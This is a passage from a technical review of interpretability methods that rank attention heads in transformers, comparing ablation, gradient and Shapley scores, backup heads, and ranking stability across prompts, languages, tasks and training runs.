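Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, looked for redundancy in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones, counting an answer as correct only if the whole list was right.

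The study compares a gradient score with single ablation. The gradient score is the size of the loss gradient for a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. The single-ablation score is the fall in accuracy under mean ablation. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting, or 0.73 and 0.34 with zero ablation. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 across nine reversal runs and from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten sorting runs.

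Ye treats single ablation as the measure of a component's true importance and concludes that gradients fail on sorting. Components that the gradient ranks at least six places too high by this standard are "Gradient Bloats", and those it ranks at least six places too low are "Hidden Heroes". Ye then ablated the Bloats of each sorting model separately and together:

| Seed | Rank correlation | Intact accuracy (%) | Average drop, one Bloat | Drop, Bloats together |
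|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.55 | 78 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 123 | 0.64 | 78 | 4.0 | 52 |
| 456 | 0.00 | 65 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 789 | 0.21 | 64 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 1010 | 0.26 | 66 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 2020 | −0.18 | 67 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 3030 | 0.41 | 72 | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 0.15 | 73 | −0.5 | 73 |
| 5050 | 0.49 | 72 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 6060 | 0.20 | 72 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 71 | 3.1 | 43.8 |

Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict. That overstates the interaction, because 3.1 points is the average drop from removing one component, and the joint test removes several. The sorting models averaged 3.5 Bloat heads each. If the joint test removed all of them, their separate effects would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that. In the run with seed 42, removing even two typical Bloats should cause an 18-point drop, yet the joint drop was only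 14 points.

A fourfold excess is still large, and in two runs the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, but these results don't prove that the heads back each other up. Heads that contribute independently to the logits could produce the same pattern, because exact-match accuracy can stay level while the model's margin of confidence shrinks, then fall sharply once it is gone. A continuous measure, such as the logit of the correct number, would help distinguish backup from independent contributions.

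Single ablation was a poor standard for judging the gradient score. Ye also removed the top two components of each class as a pair. On sorting, removing the Bloats, which the gradient supposedly overvalued, lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, while removing the Heroes lowered it by 13.9, although the results varied a lot between runs. On reversal, where the two scores mostly agreed, removing the Heroes did more harm, lowering accuracy by 36.4 points against 10.1 for the Bloats.

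Some of the disagreement comes from the gradient score. On sorting, the average gradient in the last layer was less than a third of that in layer 1 (counting from zero), which helps explain why layer 1 had 21 of the 35 Bloat heads and the last layer had none. Michel and colleagues rescaled their gradient scores within each layer, which would remove this difference, but Ye didn't test a rescaled version. Ye's study also had no Shapley baseline. With 20 components, an exact calculation needs about a million coalitions, and sampling would need far fewer.

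### Repair in other mechanisms

There are no labelled backup heads outside the IOI circuit, so Gong and colleagues checked conditional co-ablation there by applying their freezing test to one head at a time. After ablating a set of primary heads, they froze another head and measured its repair by the further drop in performance.

They did this for four sets of primaries (name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) with three prompt templates each. The first two sets used the IOI margin, and the other two used the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Scores and repair came from different prompts. The rank correlation between them was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but weak:

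| Primaries removed | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name-movers | 0.204 |
| Induction | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.030 |
| Mean | 0.123 |

The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.047 to 0.201, so the agreement is probably real. But it is too weak for the ranking as a whole to predict how much each head repairs. Many heads may repair almost nothing, which would make their order mostly noise. Gong and colleagues report no other score on this test, so the test doesn't show whether single ablation would do worse.

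Negative name-movers may have inflated the freezing losses on IOI, and they could also weaken the correlation. The freezing test would count such a head as one that repairs. But conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much their effects grow after the removal, so it would rank this head low because its effect on the margin shrinks.

### Eight larger models

Gong and colleagues also compared conditional co-ablation with single ablation on eight other language models. The primaries were each model's four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what came after the current token last time. They used each method to choose ten more heads, based on the same 16 calibration sequences. They then removed all fourteen heads and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct token on 64 new sequences. The table gives that fall divided by the fall from removing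 the primaries and ten random heads, so 1 means no better than random. AtP* is the gradient method from the IOI comparison, and the last column uses the ten next-strongest induction heads.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | AtP* | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
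| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 | 3.75 |

Conditional co-ablation and single ablation both beat random selection on all eight models. Conditional co-ablation beat single ablation on five of the eight, though its lead on Pythia-410M was negligible. Its average is higher only because of Qwen. Without that model, single ablation averages 4.41 and conditional co-ablation 3.55.

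Gong and colleagues call this circuit completion, but the test measures only the damage from removing a set of heads together with the primary heads. A head that was important in the intact model can score well without being a backup, as the heads that AtP* chose on IOI suggest.

The Qwen result is the best evidence here that single ablation can miss important heads in a larger model. Ablating the set of heads found by conditional co-ablation did about seven times as much damage as ablating the set found by single ablation. But the set found by AtP*, which uses only the intact model, did almost as much damage, so the heads responsible for the damage probably weren't dormant.

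## Stability of head rankings across prompts, tasks and training runs

In their test on eight larger models, Gong and colleagues chose heads with one set of 16 sequences, so other sequences might have led to other heads. If a head ranks third in one run and fortieth in the next, its rank is a poor reason to prune it or to include it in a circuit. Five things can change a ranking:

- **The random draws behind the estimate.** Two Shapley estimates from different orders differ even on the same model and prompts.
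- **The prompts.** A new sample of the same kind of sentence gives slightly different scores.
- **The task or language.** A head may matter for one and not for another.
- **The fine-tuning seed.** This sets random details of the last stage of training, such as the order of the examples.
- **The pretraining seed.** This sets the model's starting weights, before it has learned anything.

Prasanna and colleagues (2020) studied fine-tuning seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared models that differ only in their pretraining seed. The table lists the main evidence on each kind of variation.

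| What changes | What stays the same | Study | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Model | Held and Yang | Shapley values |
| Prompts | Model and task | Gong and colleagues | Conditional co-ablation and single ablation |
| Language | Fine-tuned model | Held and Yang | Shapley values |
| Grammatical construction | Fine-tuned model | Fekete and Bjerva | Shapley values |
| Dataset | Pretrained model | Hao and colleagues | Gradient-based attribution |
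| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained model | Prasanna and colleagues | Pruned subnetworks |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture and training data | Bali and colleagues | Attention patterns |

None of these studies measured both Shapley values and single-ablation scores for attention heads across the same changes in prompts, tasks or training runs. Gong and colleagues came closest by testing single ablation and a joint method on the same four samples of prompts.

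### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If head $i$ is $d_i$ places apart in two rankings of $n$ heads, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Spearman's rank correlation treats every position alike, although anyone looking for a circuit cares mostly about the top. If the eight highest of 144 heads trade places with the next eight, so that 16 heads move eight places each, the correlation is still 0.998, yet the two top-eight lists have no head in common. If instead the top eight stay where they are and the other 136 heads fall into a random order, the correlation averages only 0.16.

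A top-$k$ overlap measures the shortlist directly. Gong and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two top-eight lists that share seven heads contain nine distinct heads in total, so their overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. Two lists of eight heads drawn at random from 141 would share about half a head on average.

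The Pearson correlation compares scores instead of ranks, so a few large scores can dominate it. If four of 144 heads score 1.0 on two tasks and the rest get unrelated random scores between 0 and 0.1, the Pearson correlation between the tasks is about 0.97, while the Spearman correlation is about 0.08. The Pearson correlation is high because the same four heads matter on both tasks, while the Spearman correlation mostly reflects the random order of the other 140.

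Noise also limits how high any of these correlations can go. If each estimate is a true score plus independent noise, two estimates of the same scores have an expected Pearson correlation of

$$r = \frac{V}{V+E},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true scores across heads and $E$ is the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, repeating the measurement gives a correlation of 0.5, although nothing about the model has changed. A correlation of 0.5 between two languages therefore means little until somebody has measured the correlation between two estimates for the same language.

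### Repeated Shapley estimates

Held and Yang ran their search for harmful heads three times and found the same set of heads with negative Shapley values each time. This suggests that the extreme bottom of the ranking is stable, but it doesn't test the rest. The method also selects only reliably negative heads, which excludes the borderline ones that would be most likely to change from run to run.

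Complete agreement across three runs doesn't rule out a fair amount of instability. If each of four harmful heads independently had a 90% chance of being selected in any one run, and no other head were ever selected, all three runs would still select the same heads about 28% of the time.

Single ablation gives exactly the same scores when repeated if it uses zero or mean ablation on a fixed set of examples, because it involves no random draws. Resample ablation has some noise. Shapley sampling uses random orders of heads, so its scores vary between runs, and it needs many orders to make that variation small. Shapley rankings could be more stable than single-ablation rankings only in other ways, such as by changing less when the prompts change.

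### New samples of prompts

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 candidate heads of the IOI circuit by conditional co-ablation on four samples of 96 prompts. All four used the same sentence template, with different names, places and objects. Four samples make six pairs of rankings, and the average agreement between pairs was:

| Measure | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, all 141 heads | 0.913 | 0.032 |
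| Overlap of the top 8 | 0.852 | 0.105 |
| Overlap of the top 20 | 0.806 | 0.056 |

The average overlap of 0.852 reflects close agreement among the four samples. It is only possible if two pairs of samples have identical top-eight lists and the other four pairs share seven of eight heads. The samples therefore produced just two different lists, which differ by one head. In the top 20, two lists shared about 18 heads on average.

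The rest of the ranking changed more. With 141 heads, a correlation of 0.913 corresponds to a typical change of about 17 places (the root mean square of $d_i$). Heads whose effect barely grows when the name-movers are removed have scores close to zero, so small changes in the prompts can reorder them. The correlation here understates how stable the shortlist is, whereas in the 0.998 example it overstated it.

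Gong and colleagues don't report the same measures for single ablation. They do report how well each method separated the eight documented backups from the other heads on each sample, measured by ROC-AUC:

| Ranking | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.599 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.597 |
| AtP* | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.666 | 0.665 |
| Removed-state effect | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.755 |
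| Conditional co-ablation | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

Single ablation's score varied by 0.017 between its best and worst prompt samples, and conditional co-ablation's varied by 0.011. The gap between the methods was about 0.34, so an unlucky sample of prompts can't explain why single ablation did worse. Single ablation's consistency also shows that a ranking can be stable without being good at finding backup heads.

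However, a steady AUC is weaker evidence of stability than a steady ranking. The AUC depends only on how the eight backups rank relative to the other heads, so it doesn't change if two backups trade places or two other heads do. These figures therefore don't show whether single ablation's top-eight list was stable.

Conditional co-ablation doesn't seem to need many prompts. Its AUC was 0.931 with 16 prompts, 0.937 with 32 and 0.941 with 96. Changing the wording mattered slightly more. Two other templates, including one that begins "After" and uses the verb "handed", gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. Gong and colleagues don't report how much the top eight heads overlap between templates, so the heads themselves may have changed more than the AUC did.

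Changing the prompt design can alter a head ranking far more than drawing new prompts from the same design. In patching experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, the rank of induction head 5.5 shifted with the prompt design. The variation measured with one template is therefore best read as a lower limit on how much a ranking can change, for both Shapley values and single ablation.

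### Fifteen languages and one outlier

Held and Yang also compared Shapley values across the 15 languages of XNLI. They used the same fine-tuned model for every language, and XNLI contains the same examples in each, so neither the weights nor the content can explain differences in the scores. The Spearman correlations were high among 14 of the languages but much lower between those and Swahili.

If the 512 shared examples happen to inflate a head's rank, they probably do so in every language, because the sentences mean the same thing. Part of the noise is then common to all 15 rankings and raises the correlations. Using independent examples for each language would test stability more strictly but make the effect of language harder to isolate.

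The fifth head in layer six had a positive Shapley value in Swahili and a strongly negative one in the other 14 languages. Pruning it should therefore help in those 14 languages but may hurt in Swahili. This head can't account for much of Swahili's low correlation, because if a single head rose from last place to 50th while the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.98. Many other heads must also have changed rank for Swahili to be a major outlier.

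Held and Yang note that Swahili had the least text of these languages in XLM-R's pretraining data. They leave open whether the cause is something about the language or the way the model learns languages with little data.

Sampling noise is another possible cause. The Shapley values in each language add up to the accuracy that the heads provide, so they are smaller where the model is less accurate, and noise affects their order more. XLM-R scores 63.4% in Swahili and 84.1% in English, against a chance level of about 33%. But low accuracy alone is an unlikely explanation, because XLM-R scores only 65.9% in Urdu, which isn't an outlier.

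Changing the task altered which heads were harmful more than changing the language usually did. Heads that hurt performance on XNLI in English were not reliably harmful in part-of-speech tagging. Each task used a separately fine-tuned copy of the model, so the difference could come from the task, the fine-tuning run or both.

In this analysis, Held and Yang did not compute single-ablation scores or cross-language correlations for the gradient score. The correlation between languages may be high only because the same model is doing the same task. If so, a single-ablation ranking, which takes little compute, might be just as consistent.

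### Sixty-seven grammatical constructions

Fekete and Bjerva looked at much finer differences between tasks. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 constructions, which are grouped into 13 categories.

Two classifiers, one built on BERT and the other on RoBERTa, were trained to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair. The training set combined 800 pairs from every construction, and training adjusted small added matrices instead of the original weights. The ungrammatical sentences were shuffled so that the two sentences in a pair usually differed in more than one word and the classifier had to rely on the construction.

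Each construction had its own list of 144 Shapley values. Fekete and Bjerva sorted the 67 lists into ten groups with $k$-means, which starts from random centres and repeatedly assigns each list to the nearest one. Constructions from the same grammatical category were often in the same group. For example, one group consisted mostly of sentences with negative polarity items, words like "ever" that normally need a negation or a question. Six of the ten groups in BERT had a recognisable counterpart in RoBERTa.

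This comparison tests whether two constructions that use similar heads in one model also use similar heads in the other. It doesn't match individual heads between models, so it works even though head 3.4 in BERT has no particular relation to head 3.4 in RoBERTa.

The groups are less stable than the six matches suggest. Fekete and Bjerva ran $k$-means 100 more times on each model's Shapley values and measured how well each result matched the original ten groups. Their measure, purity, is the share of constructions that land in the matching group. They also tested random groups:

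| Groups tested | Match with original BERT groups | Match with original RoBERTa groups |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on BERT | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| New runs on RoBERTa | 0.530 | 0.765 |
| Random groups | 0.277 | 0.285 |

Rerunning the grouping on BERT's unchanged Shapley values put only about half the constructions back in their original groups, a slightly worse match than RoBERTa's groups gave. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that independent runs don't seem to differ significantly. Because BERT's groups vary this much between runs, the agreement between the two models is also hard to judge. Both models' groups clearly did better than random groups, so they share some structure.

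One reason may be that a single group in BERT holds 25 of the 67 constructions, and these 25 come from nine categories. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that BERT distinguishes constructions less finely because it was trained on a tenth as much text as RoBERTa. Noise could produce a similar mixture, since each construction's scores come from only 100 sentence pairs. Repeating the Shapley estimate with new head orders or new sentence pairs would help decide between these explanations, but the purity test repeats only the clustering.

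### Removing one construction's top heads

Fekete and Bjerva then used pruning to test whether constructions in the same group rely on the same heads. They removed the ten heads with the highest Shapley values for one construction, about 7% of the total, from BERT and measured the loss of accuracy on all 67 constructions. If the constructions in a group do rely on the same heads, accuracy should fall more within that group than outside it.

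It did so significantly in three of the six groups that BERT shares with RoBERTa:

| Group | Corrected $p$-value | More damage within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Reflexives and pronouns | below 0.000001 | Yes |
| Questions and other moved phrases | 0.000003 | Yes |
| Quantifiers | 0.11 | Not significant |
| "Wh" words against "that" | 0.16 | Not significant |
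| Island effects (limits on moving phrases) | 0.33 | No |

In the same test, only two of 125 random groups showed a difference of this kind, so the three positive results are very unlikely to be luck.

These results are less surprising than they seem because each group consists of constructions with similar Shapley values, so its members tend to have similar top-ten lists. Removing one member's top heads therefore removes many of the others' top heads. The results mainly confirm that Shapley values identify heads the model depends on, and they don't prove that the groups correspond to grammatical theory.

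The comparison also seems to include cases in which a construction loses its own top heads. Fekete and Bjerva note that a group of two constructions gives four data points, which is possible only if each construction is tested with both lists of top heads removed. Half of the "within-group" results in such a group therefore come from removing a construction's own top heads. The share is smaller in larger groups, but including these results still makes the damage within a group look bigger.

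Fekete and Bjerva found that removing the ten heads with the highest Shapley values for one construction can also impair related constructions, while doing much less damage to unrelated ones. They didn't test single ablation, which may behave the same way, so their experiment can't show whether Shapley rankings transfer better.

### Datasets and fine-tuning runs

Hao and colleagues used their gradient-based attribution score to compare head importance between datasets. They fine-tuned BERT on four datasets to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), and whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2). For each pair of datasets, they correlated the scores of all the heads.

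The scores for the three sentence-pair tasks were strongly correlated, but the important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. Hao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning uses the same subset of heads for similar tasks.

They used the Pearson correlation, so the result may depend largely on a few heads with high scores. That is fine for checking whether the most important heads are the same, but it leaves the order of the others unknown. They also didn't compare two fine-tuning runs on the same dataset, so some of the difference between SST-2 and the other tasks could come from the fine-tuning run instead of the task. The run probably isn't the main cause, because the three similar tasks also had separate runs and still agreed.

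Hao and colleagues had single-ablation scores for these heads in the pruning part of the same study, but they didn't report how those scores correlate between datasets.

Fine-tuning runs on the same task start from the same pretrained weights, so the rank of a given head, such as head 6.5, can be compared directly across runs. Older evidence suggests that the set of heads worth keeping can still vary a lot. Held and Yang cite Prasanna and colleagues' finding that methods that alternate between pruning and retraining are highly unstable, because many different subnetworks reach the same performance once trained.

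Redundancy between heads can explain this. If either of two heads can do a job, one run may keep the first head and another the second. Further training then adapts each model to the heads it has left, which makes the two models differ even more.

Held and Yang contrast this instability with the consistency of their Shapley values across languages, but they scored one fixed model in 15 languages, while Prasanna and colleagues studied separately trained networks. Shapley values might vary just as much between fine-tuning runs. In Ye's small sorting models, at least, the agreement between a gradient score and single ablation depended heavily on the training seed.

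### Why head numbers don't match between pretraining runs

Since head outputs add up, a layer's total stays the same if its heads 3 and 7 trade places, along with all their weights:

$$\sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x) = \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_{\pi(h)}(x)$$

for any reordering $\pi$. For GPT-2 small, that gives $(12!)^{12}$, or about $10^{104}$, ways to number the heads of exactly the same model.

Random starting weights determine which head in a layer takes on a given role. Head 9.6 is a name-mover in the published GPT-2 small, but in a retrained copy that role could belong to any head in the layer, or to none. Comparing importance scores by head number would then give a correlation of about zero within each layer, even if the two models had identical heads in a different order.

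Bali and colleagues match heads by their attention patterns instead. On the same prompt, the patterns from two models are tables with the same rows and columns, which makes them directly comparable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a head from one model, called the anchor, and record its attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts.
2. Compare them with the patterns of every head in the same layer of a second model. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables are proportional and 0 when they have no weight in common.
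3. Average over the prompts and keep the best match in the second model.
4. Repeat for all the other models and average the results.

For head $h$ in anchor model $m$, with $N$ models and a set of prompts $\mathcal P$, the stability score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal P}\cos\!\left(A^m_h(p),\,A^n_j(p)\right),$$

where $A(p)$ is a head's attention pattern on prompt $p$ and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$.

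They applied this to 26 configurations of GPT-like models. They trained 50 copies of each two-, four- and eight-layer configuration on 2 billion tokens of web text, and five copies of the 12-layer GPT-2 small on 9 billion tokens.

### Unstable heads in the middle layers

Heads in the first and last layers usually had close matches in the other copies, while heads in the middle layers didn't. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but left the pattern unchanged. Most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, although middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

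The score measures how closely anchor heads resemble their best matches among several candidates, so 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Two anchor heads can also match the same head. This makes high scores easier to get in layers where the heads are similar. Bali and colleagues found that heads are more alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle layers. Part of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect the variety of heads there rather than instability, and one-to-one matching would help to separate the two.

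Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts. The way cosine similarity is calculated probably contributes too. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head. This shared entry makes the cosine similarity of any two heads at least 0.2 on a 5-token prompt, but only at least 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

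Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. Training with AdamW, an algorithm that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads substantially more consistent across copies. The residual stream, which carries the combined output of all the heads, was much more stable than the heads. Different copies may therefore reach similar results while dividing the work differently among their heads.

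Bali and colleagues find that, in deeper layers, unstable heads tend to matter more than the other heads in the same layer, so the top of a ranking could carry over least well to another pretraining run. But a similar attention pattern doesn't guarantee similar importance. Two heads can attend to the same tokens and write different information to the residual stream, and a backup head can have the same pattern as a primary head while contributing much less. Bali and colleagues don't compare Shapley or single-ablation rankings between copies.

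The eight documented backup heads all come from one training run of GPT-2 small. They are in layers 9 to 11, where attention patterns should be fairly consistent across runs if the eight-layer result carries over. But nobody in these studies checked whether a retrained copy has the same number of backups or relies on them to the same extent.

One way to compare head importance across training runs would be to match the heads one to one and then correlate their scores. Another is to compare the total score of each layer, which doesn't depend on how its heads are numbered. The totals would show whether importance moves between layers, but not whether it moves between heads in the same layer.

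### Whether Shapley rankings should be steadier

Shapley values may vary less than single-ablation scores between prompts or training runs. They split each interaction $m(T)$ equally among the heads in $T$, so a change in $m(T)$ moves those heads' Shapley values by only $1/|T|$ as much as it moves their single-ablation scores.

Take the earlier example of the primary head P, its backup B and the independent head C. Suppose the strength of the backup differs between training runs, so that B alone is worth 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4, and P and B together are always worth 2.5:

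| Value of B alone | Single ablation: P, B, C | Shapley value: P, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.9, 0, 0.5 | 1.7, 0.8, 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 0.1, 0, 0.5 | 1.3, 1.2, 0.5 |

Single ablation ranks P above C in the first run, equal to C in the second, and below C in the third, but the Shapley ranking is the same in all three. P has the same function in every run, and only the strength of its backup differs.

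When heads work in series, the Shapley ranking can be less stable than the single-ablation ranking. Suppose heads X and Y are worth nothing alone but are worth 2.6 together in one case and 3.4 in another, while an independent head Z is worth 1.5 in both. Single ablation ranks X and Y above Z in both cases. Their Shapley values are 1.3 each in the first case, which puts them below Z, and 1.7 each in the second, which puts them above it. The Shapley values change less than the ablation scores, but they are also closer together, so a smaller change can reorder the heads.

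Finding out which effect is larger in a real model requires measuring both. In GPT-2 small, scoring the heads on four prompt samples would take about four times as long as the 50-minute Shapley run estimated earlier. The Shapley estimates would also have to be repeated on the same prompts with new head orders, to distinguish sampling noise from sensitivity to the prompts.
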